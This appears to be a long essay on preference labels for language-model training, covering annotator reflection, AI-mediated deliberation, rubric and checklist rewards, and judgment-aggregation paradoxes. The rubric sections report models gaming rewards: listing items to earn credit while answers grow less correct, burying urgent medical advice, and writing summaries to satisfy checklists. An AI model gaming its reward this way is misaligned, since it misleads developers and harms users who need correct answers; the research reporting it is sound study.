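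The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making judgements consistent doesn't make them credible if they weren't credible to begin with. If an annotator believes that the higher dose is safe, reflection will help only if it leads her to check the packet.

### Annotators who review their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, used annotators' second thoughts to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. They used natural language inference, the task from one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, in which one sentence may imply another, contradict it or do neither. The procedure had three steps:

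1. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations.
2. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations for every pair, including their own, without names. They said whether each explanation made sense for its label.
3. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

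According to the first sentence in one pair, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. According to the second, they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. In the second round, the same annotator rejected that explanation, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three annotators still accepted it.

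The four annotators had given 878 distinct labels, counting a label once per pair however many people chose it. After the review, 749 remained, so 129 (14.7%) were errors by this definition. The paper also reports that annotators identified 188 pairs (37.6%) as errors. These can't all be pairs with a wrong label, because there were only 129 wrong labels. The figure may count pairs with at least one explanation that its author no longer accepted.

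Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa, once the researchers removed labels whose annotators had rejected their own explanations. When the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the annotator's three colleagues accepted, agreement rose to 0.69. Part of this increase is automatic, because the filter removes whatever colleagues reject. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence of correction, though some annotators may have deferred to others after reading their explanations. They did not defer on everything, since the pairs still had 1.5 accepted labels on average.

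The researchers then tested how well other methods could find the 129 errors without using the authors' second thoughts. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision is higher when the errors are nearer the top of the list.

| Method | Basis for suspicion | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 15 | 14.7% |
| Datamaps | A small language model has trouble learning the label | 24 | 22.8% |
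| GPT-4 | The explanations seem weak | 46 | 31.3% |
| Crowd workers | Few of 100 people chose the label in an earlier study | 35 | 32.5% |
| First-round labels | Few of the four annotators chose the label | 42 | 40.8% |
| Colleagues' reviews | Few colleagues accepted the explanations | 47 | 46.5% |

The colleagues did best, but for 53 of the 100 labels they found most suspicious, at least one annotator who had assigned the label still stood by it. Deleting all 100 would have removed those 53 along with 47 errors, which nobody still defended, and left 82 other errors in the data.

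### Would this work for preference labels?

Natural language inference suits this procedure because each label's definition determines what an explanation has to show. The dosage case is similar, because an annotator who chose the warm response because "it's kind and the dose is safe" has given a reason that can turn out to be false. A month later she might read a dissenter's note that the dose is above the limit on the packet, check it, and withdraw her label. But if both dissenters had written only that the warm response was gushing, she would learn nothing about the dose and probably stand by her choice.

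In the tone case, an annotator might explain choosing the cheerful greeting with "I like a bit of cheer" or the neutral one with "I'd rather it got to the point." Both explanations are equally sensible, and everyone could accept both, so the procedure would detect no error. That is the right result if the labels are only about taste.

The procedure works less well when a choice involves a trade-off. An annotator can accept "it's kinder" as a good reason for one response and "it's more accurate" as a good reason for the other without deciding which matters more. A second round for preference labels should therefore also have annotators reconsider their choice after reading all the reasons. HelpSteer3-Preference already contains a short justification for each rating, so its creators could try this if they could reach the same annotators again. It would be slow, though. Weber-Genzel and colleagues'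 annotators each spent about 41 hours on 500 pairs of sentences, and chatbot responses are usually much longer.

### Leaving the review to language models

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to avoid this work by using language models for both rounds. Four models wrote explanations for every label they could justify on the same 500 pairs, then scored each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it supported its label. Three of the models explained all three labels for every pair, while the human annotators had explained an average of 1.76 labels per pair.

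The models also gave an explanation a higher score when they rated it alone. The average score given by Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, fell from 0.85 to 0.64 when it was given the explanations from all four models together. This suggests that a reviewer, human or model, should see the competing explanations before judging any of them.

Zuo and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that language models often match human annotators at detecting errors. They tested four models with three kinds of prompt each. Average precision at finding the errors, which were labels that the annotators themselves had disowned, ranged from 13.6% to 26.8%. A random order scores 14.7%, and only one of the twelve combinations did better than Datamaps. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a language model can only guess which labels the annotators would no longer defend.

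In a second test, the researchers trained small models on the labels and compared their predictions with the answers that 100 crowd workers had given on other pairs. Removing the labels that annotators had disowned made the predictions worse, raising the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between the predicted and actual shares of answers, from 0.17 to 0.25. Removing the labels that language models had rejected usually raised it less, and the predictions improved on another measure.

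The crowd workers never reviewed their answers, so the target probably includes the kinds of mistakes that the annotators had withdrawn. The annotators' second thoughts therefore may not have damaged the data. Revising labels can make a dataset a worse record of what people first say but a better record of what they would say after reflection, so developers have to decide which they want before they can call the change an improvement.

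### What annotators read before they choose

Annotators can reflect only on what they have read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read chatbot responses before choosing one. The study used 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, and 300 people judged ten each, so every comparison had three annotators. The screen blurred all the text except what was under the mouse cursor, so the cursor's movements showed roughly which words people read and for how long.

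Many people didn't read to the end. They skipped more words late in a response than early on, and more in the response they rejected (about 22 on average) than in the one they chose (about 16). If the warm response gives its dose in the last line, some annotators may never see it. Looking for disagreement wouldn't identify them, because people read about the same share of the words whether they agreed with each other (58%) or not (57%). Even careful readers pass over some short words too quickly for the software to count them as read.

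People reread something in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%. Of those who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last. de Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check. It could also be rationalisation, if people had already decided and wanted to feel good about their choice. Someone testing her decision would have as much reason to reread the response she was about to reject.

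People who agreed were more likely to have reread something, while people who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses. The researchers take rereading as a sign of careful review and going back and forth as a sign of indecision. But the participants chose how to read, so this doesn't show that rereading improves labels. Easier comparisons might produce both more agreement and a different way of reading. Researchers could test whether rereading helps by requiring it of a random half of annotators, using comparisons in which one response is known to be wrong.

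### Asking annotators where they stand

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) asked for much more demanding reflection. Its 30 crowd workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements written for the study, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them and explained how their background had shaped their reactions. The researchers later interviewed five of the workers.

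One participant rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and might exclude bilingual people who spoke English fluently. This looks like a correction, because the task defined fairness partly as ensuring equal opportunities, and the requirement she noticed counted against her rating under that definition.

A beauty advertisement promised "flawless fairness". One participant said this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another objected that it told her she wasn't pretty enough. Their explanations help us understand why they disagreed but don't show that either misreported her reaction. Reflection can therefore make a label easier to interpret without giving anyone a reason to change it.

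The study can't show how often reflection corrects a judgement, because the researchers don't report how many people changed their minds and had no comparison group that only reread the texts. They also filled the texts with cues about discrimination and asked people how their identity shaped what they saw, so some participants may have looked for unfairness because they thought they were supposed to. Arzberger and colleagues report that engagement was sometimes performative.

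Reflection also led some participants to recall painful experiences or feel guilty about their advantages. Others wrote very little, such as the single word "Women" as an explanation. The task took 32 minutes on average. At £9 an hour, that comes to about £2.40 per text, compared with 50 cents per label in Ghafouri and colleagues' example project budget. A developer could afford this for a few difficult comparisons but probably not for a whole dataset.

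### Which value is wiser?

Asking where a value came from doesn't settle whether someone should act on it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people to compare the values themselves. They collect the answers in a "moral graph", a network in which an arrow from one value to another means people consider the second wiser in a particular situation.

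By their definition, someone considers value A wiser than value B if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs B in that situation. This might be because A captures what really mattered about B or balances B against something else that matters. Like reflective equilibrium, the definition doesn't require a final theory of what is good.

The researchers tried this with 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions for a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should pay attention to in its answer, and summarised each person's value on a card. Each participant then read three stories written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. If most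 of those who judged a change thought the person had become wiser, the researchers added it to the graph as an arrow.

The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants agreed, for example, that it is wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other high-ranking values. About 89% of participants thought the graph was fair, even if their own value didn't win.

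This approach may help with the annotator who knows the dose is unsafe but still ranks comfort higher, and whose label neither the packet nor Hume's procedure could change. She might agree that it is wiser to reassure people in ways they can safely act on. If she changed her label for that reason, she would keep what she valued about comfort and would not just be giving in to the others.

It is much less certain whether the arrows in the study represent gains in wisdom. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain, so participants may have been responding to persuasive writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's biases could affect the results. A simple check would be to show other participants an equally good story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If most of them also said that this person had become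 wiser, the votes would be measuring how persuasive the stories are rather than which values are wiser.

Participants also judged somebody else's change of mind, and the study didn't test whether they would adopt the wiser value themselves or label responses differently afterwards. The method improves on ordinary preference labels mainly because participants answer a better question, but the graph still depends on majority votes. The 500 participants read three stories each, which gives at most 15 votes per arrow on average.

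### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Rawls described one person's reflection, but people often change their minds by talking to others. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that lets people deliberate without meeting. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

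Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted many group statements, and a personalised reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined these predictions to select a few statements, and the members then ranked these statements. After members criticised the winning statement in writing, the system produced revised statements and the group voted again.

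Agreement, measured as the larger side's share minus the smaller side's, rose by about eight points on average after deliberation. An 80/20 split counts as 60 points on this measure. In the first set of groups, the percentage of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Two control experiments help to explain these results. In one, 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not increase, so learning what the others thought was not enough. In the other, the system sometimes wrote new statements without using the criticisms. People preferred the statements that used them, so they weren't just favouring whatever came last or had taken them more effort.

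Conformity is harder to rule out. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29–32% of the time and the minority 20–26%. But the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up only 29% of their groups. There was also no significant link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority.

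Another experiment, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, gives some evidence against simple conformity. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and we would not expect a minority view to gain that much support if people were only giving in to the majority. Persuasion could still explain the change, because the system is designed to write statements that people will endorse, and a well-written statement may win support for a weak argument. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the way the statements leaned and the way people's views moved, but this doesn't show that the wording had no effect.

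None of this shows that people's views became more accurate. The questions had no answer key, and the experiment with the representative sample left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that citizens' assemblies usually include. The system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement, as Tessler and colleagues warn. If five annotators used it to discuss the painkiller without having read the packet, they might all come to accept a sensitive, balanced statement that recommends the wrong dose, which would raise their agreement from 20 points to 100.

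The system may also serve some people better than others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. An annotator who noticed the dose but explained it awkwardly might then have less influence than a more articulate colleague who missed it.

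### Telling an improvement from a change

An annotator who changes her label after reflection may have spotted a mistake, but she may also have followed the group, been swayed by an argument's fluency, or become too tired to care. If she keeps her label and gives a better reason for it, she may have invented the reason afterwards. A developer could test for each of these explanations by randomly assigning annotators to different kinds of second labeling round.

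| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Include comparisons with a known right answer | Wrong labels change more often than right ones |
| Conformity | Show some annotators invented votes, without reasons | Labels move towards whichever response seems to be winning |
| Persuasion | Show equally fluent arguments, some sound and some unsound | Unsound arguments change as many labels as sound ones |
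| Fatigue | Repeat comparisons early and late in a session, with nothing new to read | Labels change more often late in the session |
| Rationalisation | Secretly reverse an annotator's recorded choice and ask her to explain it | She defends a choice that she never made |

Psychologists already use the test to detect rationalisation. Like the invented votes, it involves deceiving participants, so researchers would have to tell them so afterwards and discard the affected labels.

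Suppose 100 annotators have chosen the unsafe dose and another 100 the safe one, and all of them then read a discussion of the two responses. If 40 of the first group and 5 of the second change their labels, the share of correct labels rises from 50% to 67.5%. If 40 people in each group change, the share stays at 50%, even though 80 people have changed their minds and could probably all explain why. To tell whether the discussion improved the labels, the developer therefore has to know how many people switched in each direction and which label was correct, not just how many switched or why.

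Neither direction of change is correct in the tone case, so she would need a different test. She could wait a month, tell the annotators what had influenced them, and ask again. An annotator who switched to the neutral greeting because of invented votes might switch back on learning that they were invented. If a colleague had instead persuaded her that the cheerful greeting becomes tiresome by the hundredth visit, she might keep her new label and be able to say what she had overlooked. But she might also keep it because she has grown used to neutral greetings, in which case her taste has changed and her earlier label wasn't a mistake.

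## Can written criteria take the place of an overall label?

A developer can tell whether a discussion improved a set of labels only if she knows which labels were right. Sometimes she can establish this in advance by writing down what a good response must do. For the dosage question, her list might begin with "states the maximum daily dose printed on the packet". Annotators then judge whether each response meets that criterion, in addition to or instead of choosing the better response.

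Written criteria give other people something specific to dispute. If an annotator says only that the warm response is better, she may be judging its dose, its tone or both, and a colleague who disagrees has to guess which. If she says that it states the right dose, anyone with the packet can show that she is wrong, and she can accept the correction and still prefer a warm tone. The two dissenters, who may just have disliked the gushing prose, now have to check the dose too.

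*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when judges apply the same checklist to two responses, a developer can work out the overall preference from the scores, but can't work out from a preference alone which criteria either response met.

### Scoring attributes separately

In the simplest method, the developer picks a few qualities to use for every prompt, a judge scores each response on each quality, and a rule combines the scores. For example, in one baseline from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), an AI judge rates responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, and the response with the higher average wins.

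Suppose an annotator who believes both doses are safe scores the warm response 5, 5, 5 and 4 on these qualities, and the plain one 4, 3, 5 and 4. The warm response has the higher average, 4.75 to 4. Then she reads the packet and lowers the warm response's truthfulness score to 1, which gives the plain response the higher average, 4 to 3.75. Her other scores still show that she likes the warm response's manner, which a flipped overall label would not show.

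The margin is thin, though, and averaging the scores lets a pleasant manner make up for a dangerous dose. If she had given the plain response 1 for helpfulness because it was curt, the unsafe answer would have won 3.75 to 3.5.

### Checking a response against a rubric

A fixed list of qualities can't mention packets or painkillers. A rubric can, because someone writes it for a particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how to train on one:

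1. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It marks each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 responses to the prompt.
3. An AI judge says whether each response meets each criterion.
4. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
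5. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. An invented rubric for the dosage question illustrates the effect these weights can have.

| Criterion | Weight | Warm response | Plain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the safe daily maximum | 1.0 | No | Yes |
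| Warns that other medicines may contain the same drug | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Reassures the user | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The unsafe response wins even though the judge answered every question correctly. The error is in the weights, where the developer can see it and fix it. The plain response will win once the first criterion's weight exceeds 1.7, the combined weight of the other three.

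Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without a formula, in which the judge reads the response and the whole rubric, then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This makes the reward harder to audit, because nobody sees how the judge weighed the criteria.

### Having a model apply a constitution

A constitution is a list of general principles meant for every prompt. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a principle from the list and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. These choices become preference labels, and training continues much as it would with labels from people.

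*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of how it used an earlier constitution. The model drew one principle for each critique or comparison and did not "look at every principle every time". Suppose five principles bear on the dosage comparison. Three concern kindness and favour the warm response, while two concern truth and safety and favour the plain one. If the model draws them equally often, 60% of its labels will favour the unsafe dose. Training on these labels will push the reward model towards the same gap of 0.41 that it learned from five human annotators, again in favour of the response that contradicts the packet.

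Halpern and colleagues say that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict. But a written list of principles is easier to correct than a set of votes. A developer can add a rule that no answer may sacrifice a safe dose for comfort, and apply it to every medical prompt at once.

### Do rubrics train better systems than preference labels?

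*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* compares checklists directly with reward models. The researchers started with 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. For each instruction, they gave a language model responses of varying quality and had it write a checklist based on the ways a response could fail. A larger model then scored two new responses on every item, with help from small programs for items that code can check, such as whether a text contains a certain word. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to favour the response with the higher weighted score. For comparison, they used two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the preferred responses instead.

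| Test | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: checkable instructions, such as format | 77.3 | 78.6 | about 76 | 76.0 |
| FollowBench: all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| InFoBench: detailed requirements | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| Arena-Hard: general requests | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval: general requests, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

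Checklists were the only method that improved every score. They did best on tests that, like checklists, consisted of explicit requirements. Skywork did best on general requests, where a judge decides which of two responses is better overall, so the paper's title overstates the result. The checklists were also worse at predicting the preferred response on RewardBench, particularly on safety, where they picked it 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The researchers say that their method is no substitute for safety training. A checklist drawn from a user's request will tend to leave out safety, because users seldom ask for it.

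Gunjal and colleagues also report large gains, but they compared rubrics with an AI judge's overall ratings rather than with reward models trained on preference labels. Their main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment, training on the judge's overall ratings alone produced a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric written from a reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. Since seeing the reference answer helped about as much as having a rubric written without one, a judge in the dosage case might do as well with the packet alone as with a rubric alone.

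Having the judge read the rubric and give one overall rating also worked better than the weighted sum. The criteria seem to have worked best as an aid to an overall judgement.

### What a list leaves out

HealthBench scores responses against rubrics, so a system trained on rubrics may do well on it without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this by comparing a model's medical answers before and after rubric training. Three leading AI models, acting as judges, preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

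The judges agreed that the trained model's answers had become more complete but less correct, relevant and concise. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. They acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they didn't test the effect of changing the weights.

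The judge that supplies the reward can also make mistakes. During training with a weaker judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A common error was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, if a rubric asks for the maximum dose and the interval between doses, the judge might give full credit for the interval alone.

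*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, using a weighted sum of the criteria. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the response gets the main decision right for the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the advice to seek care.

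The incentive to name items without analysing them was visible before any training. Naming one extra item this way raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the answer's most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

When the researchers grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them, the model regained about a third of what it had lost. It regained nearly 40% when a judge scored the whole list at once. Their full method, which also cancels a group's credit for a serious failure such as delaying urgent care, scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' separate ones. Both scores were higher than the weighted sum's, but the untrained model still did much better on the physicians' criteria.

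Grouping also has a drawback. If the dose and the two warnings in the invented rubric formed one group, the warm response would lose credit for its warnings and score only 0.11 for its reassuring manner. But the plain response would score nothing, because it gives no warnings. The developer could avoid this by keeping the dose criterion separate and either giving it enough weight or failing any answer that gets the dose wrong.

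AI models did all the judging in both studies, so doctors might have rated the answers differently. The harm also depended on the subject. In writing, judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the model trained with the weighted sum.

### When the criteria and the verdict disagree

The results so far come from single judges. When several annotators apply the same criteria, combining their answers raises another problem, even if each annotator is perfectly consistent.

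Suppose a response is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe, and three annotators judge a new answer about the painkiller. The first thinks it is accurate and safe. The second thinks the dose is right but the answer is unsafe because it doesn't mention alcohol. The third thinks the answer is safe but inaccurate because it understates the limit.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
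| First annotator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second annotator | Yes | No | No |
| Third annotator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, recounts the version that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in court cases. A defendant is liable if there was a contract and she broke it. Two of three judges find that there was a contract and two find that she broke it, but only one finds both, so the other two rule in her favour.

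If the developer takes the majority label on each criterion, she accepts the response and can give reasons that a majority supports, but she overrules two of the three annotators, who rejected it. If she takes the majority verdict instead, she rejects the response but can't say what is wrong with it or what the next draft should fix, because on each criterion most annotators passed it.

The two methods also make different mistakes. A majority that finds a response acceptable must also find it accurate and safe, so voting by verdict never accepts a response that voting by criterion would reject. Suppose each of three annotators is right about each criterion 70% of the time, independently. Voting by criterion accepts a response that is accurate and safe 61% of the time, and voting by verdict accepts it 49% of the time. If the response is accurate but unsafe, voting by criterion wrongly accepts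 it 17% of the time, and voting by verdict 11%. For medical advice, a developer might prefer voting by verdict because it is stricter, even though it rejects more good answers.

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid this choice. They considered rules that accept any consistent set of individual judgements, treat everyone equally, and decide each question only from people's answers to that question, in the same way for every question. When the questions include two independent claims and whether both are true, no such rule can always give complete and consistent collective judgements.

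The three annotators show why. The rule treats all annotators alike and all questions alike, so whether the group accepts a statement depends only on how many annotators agree with it. If two votes are enough, the group accepts "accurate", "safe" and "not acceptable", which is inconsistent. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects "accurate", so to be complete it must accept "not accurate", which has one vote. One vote must therefore be enough, but then the group also accepts "acceptable", which has one vote too and is inconsistent with "not accurate".

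Slavkovik notes that, despite results like this, there are still many ways to reach a collective judgement, though none is ideal. Voting by criterion isn't systematic, because it derives the overall verdict from the answers on the criteria and ignores how people voted on the verdict itself. Voting only on the verdict is incomplete, since it leaves the group with no view on accuracy or safety.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) suggests another way to avoid the contradiction. It proves that majority voting stays consistent whenever the logical rules connecting the questions can be broken down into conditions that each link at most two of them. "An acceptable response must be accurate" and "an acceptable response must be safe" are both such conditions. The claim that any accurate and safe response is acceptable causes the contradiction, because it links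 three questions. If the developer drops that claim, the three majorities no longer contradict one another, since a response can now pass both tests and still be unacceptable for some other reason. But the criteria then only rule responses out, and she still needs an overall verdict on the ones that remain.

### When principles conflict or don't decide

Buyl and colleagues measured how often a list of principles settles which response is better. They compare annotators to judges, who have to apply general laws to cases that the laws don't clearly decide. In one of their examples, a tired user who can't concentrate asks for help. Two annotators who accept the same principles will prefer different responses if one puts accuracy first and the other puts reducing the user's anxiety first.

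They took comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, together with 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each principle, GPT-4o said which response followed it better, or that neither did. This sorted the comparisons into three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
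- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of comparisons. In the rest, they either agreed or gave no basis for choosing, and in the latter case annotators are free to choose as they like. The tone case would probably fall in this last group.

When the principles that weren't neutral all favoured one response, human annotators chose the other 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such labels arbitrary. That seems too strong, because an annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21 principles, and a single principle counts as a consensus if the other 20 are neutral. GPT-4o may also have misapplied a principle. As an annotator, it contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus came from its own judgements.

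For comparisons where principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often each principle won against each of the others, then ranked the principles with a formula like the one for chess ratings. In the HH-RLHF labels, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful and protecting free speech ranked among the lowest. The low rank for helpfulness is unsurprising in data about harmlessness. No principle won every time, so annotators were weighing the principles rather than following a strict order.

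Reward models learned these priorities fairly well. One trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14% of the pairs of principles differently from the human labels. The language model trained with that reward model ordered 71% of them differently, compared with 69% before training, so it doesn't seem to have learned the reward model's priorities. However, the researchers measured the language model's priorities by asking it to choose between responses, and it went against the consensus in about two-thirds of cases, more often than chance. It may have been bad at this task, in which case these figures are weak evidence of the priorities behind the answers it writes.

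### Principles from labels and principles from the public

If annotators already weigh principles in their heads, a developer can try to recover those principles from their labels. Inverse Constitutional AI looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce an existing set of preference labels. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model similarly writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, and a verifier checks whether each one leads to the original label. The method revises or discards those that don't.

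This makes a set of labels easier to criticise, but it doesn't correct them. In the dosage case, most of the labels favour the warm response. A rubric that rewards giving the safe dose would favour the plain response, so it would fail the check and be discarded, while one that rewards a reassuring manner would be kept. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has the same limitation, because it trains both the model that writes the rubrics and the model that applies them to predict the recorded preference. But a developer who reads the resulting list and finds "prefers reassuring answers" near the top for medical prompts knows where to look for mistakes.

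Written criteria can also mislead the judge that uses them. In *C2* (2026), a reward model that normally reasons before choosing a response did worse when it first wrote itself a rubric. Training on misleading rubrics as well as helpful ones improved the results.

Collective Constitutional AI takes its principles from the public. People propose statements about how a chatbot should behave and vote on them, and the developer trains a model on the resulting constitution. Buyl and colleagues took their 21 principles from this project. Such a vote is still aggregation, and it involves the same choices of voting rule as a vote on whole responses. But it asks people a question they are better placed to answer. Members of the public may reasonably decide that a chatbot should put safety before comfort. They don't need to know the safe dose of a painkiller to decide this, because whoever applies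 the principle can read the dose on the packet.

### Does this only move the disagreement?

A sceptic could reply that people who disagreed about two responses will now disagree about which criteria to include, what they mean and how much each should count. There is evidence for all three. The medical rubrics left out most of the ways an answer can go wrong. People who agree that a pet code bans large dogs may still disagree about which dogs are large. And principles conflict often enough that somebody has to rank them.

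Statistics can't supply the weights either. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) note that under a weighted sum, responses that meet different criteria can earn the same reward. They instead treat the criteria like exam questions and estimate a response's quality from its pattern of passes and failures. Criteria that better separate good responses from bad ones count for more. This raised their average score by 1.7 points over standard training, but the method assumes all the criteria measure one underlying quality. If almost every response states the right dose, the dose criterion separates few of them, yet failing it matters more than failing any other.

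Still, moving a disagreement can make it smaller. Of the three annotators who chose the unsafe dose, those who misread the number will stop disagreeing once they have to answer a question about it. Detailed criteria can also resolve much of the disagreement about what words mean, as prescriptive annotation did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. And people can agree on a criterion before they know which response it will favour, which makes it harder to adjust the criterion to fit a verdict they have already reached.

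The annotator who knows the dose is unsafe and ranks comfort above safety will still disagree, but only about one weight in a published list. Whoever sets that weight can hear her reasons and answer them.

Labels can be checked against a written criterion, but writing a criterion down doesn't justify it. A developer who writes "greet users neutrally" can mark three votes for the cheerful greeting as errors, but another company could write the opposite rule with equal justification. The dosage criterion has better support because it follows from what the user wanted to know.

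Overall labels also remain useful as a check on the list. During early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models*, the model being trained sometimes wrote a summary of the answer it should have given, because a summary could satisfy the checklist. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and suit its context, including how friendly or formal it should be. When annotators keep rejecting responses that meet every criterion, they may be making a mistake, or they may have noticed something missing from the list.

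## Is a corrected preference still the annotator's own?

A developer can mark a label as an error because it breaks a written criterion, without claiming that the annotator secretly agrees. Other corrections do depend on a claim about what the annotator wants. When the annotator who chose the unsafe dose reads the packet and changes her label, it is natural to say that the new label is what she wanted all along. It would be convenient to assume the same about labels she never revisits, and to train on what annotators would prefer if they knew better. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar question, whether to measure people's welfare by what they choose or by what they would choose with better information.

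### Preferences with the mistakes taken out

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes a person's actual (or manifest) preferences, which show in what he does and says, from his informed (or true) preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. The best treatment is drug A, so his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi argues that welfare economics and ethics should be based on informed preferences, because that standard is still the person's own, with the effects of his factual errors removed.

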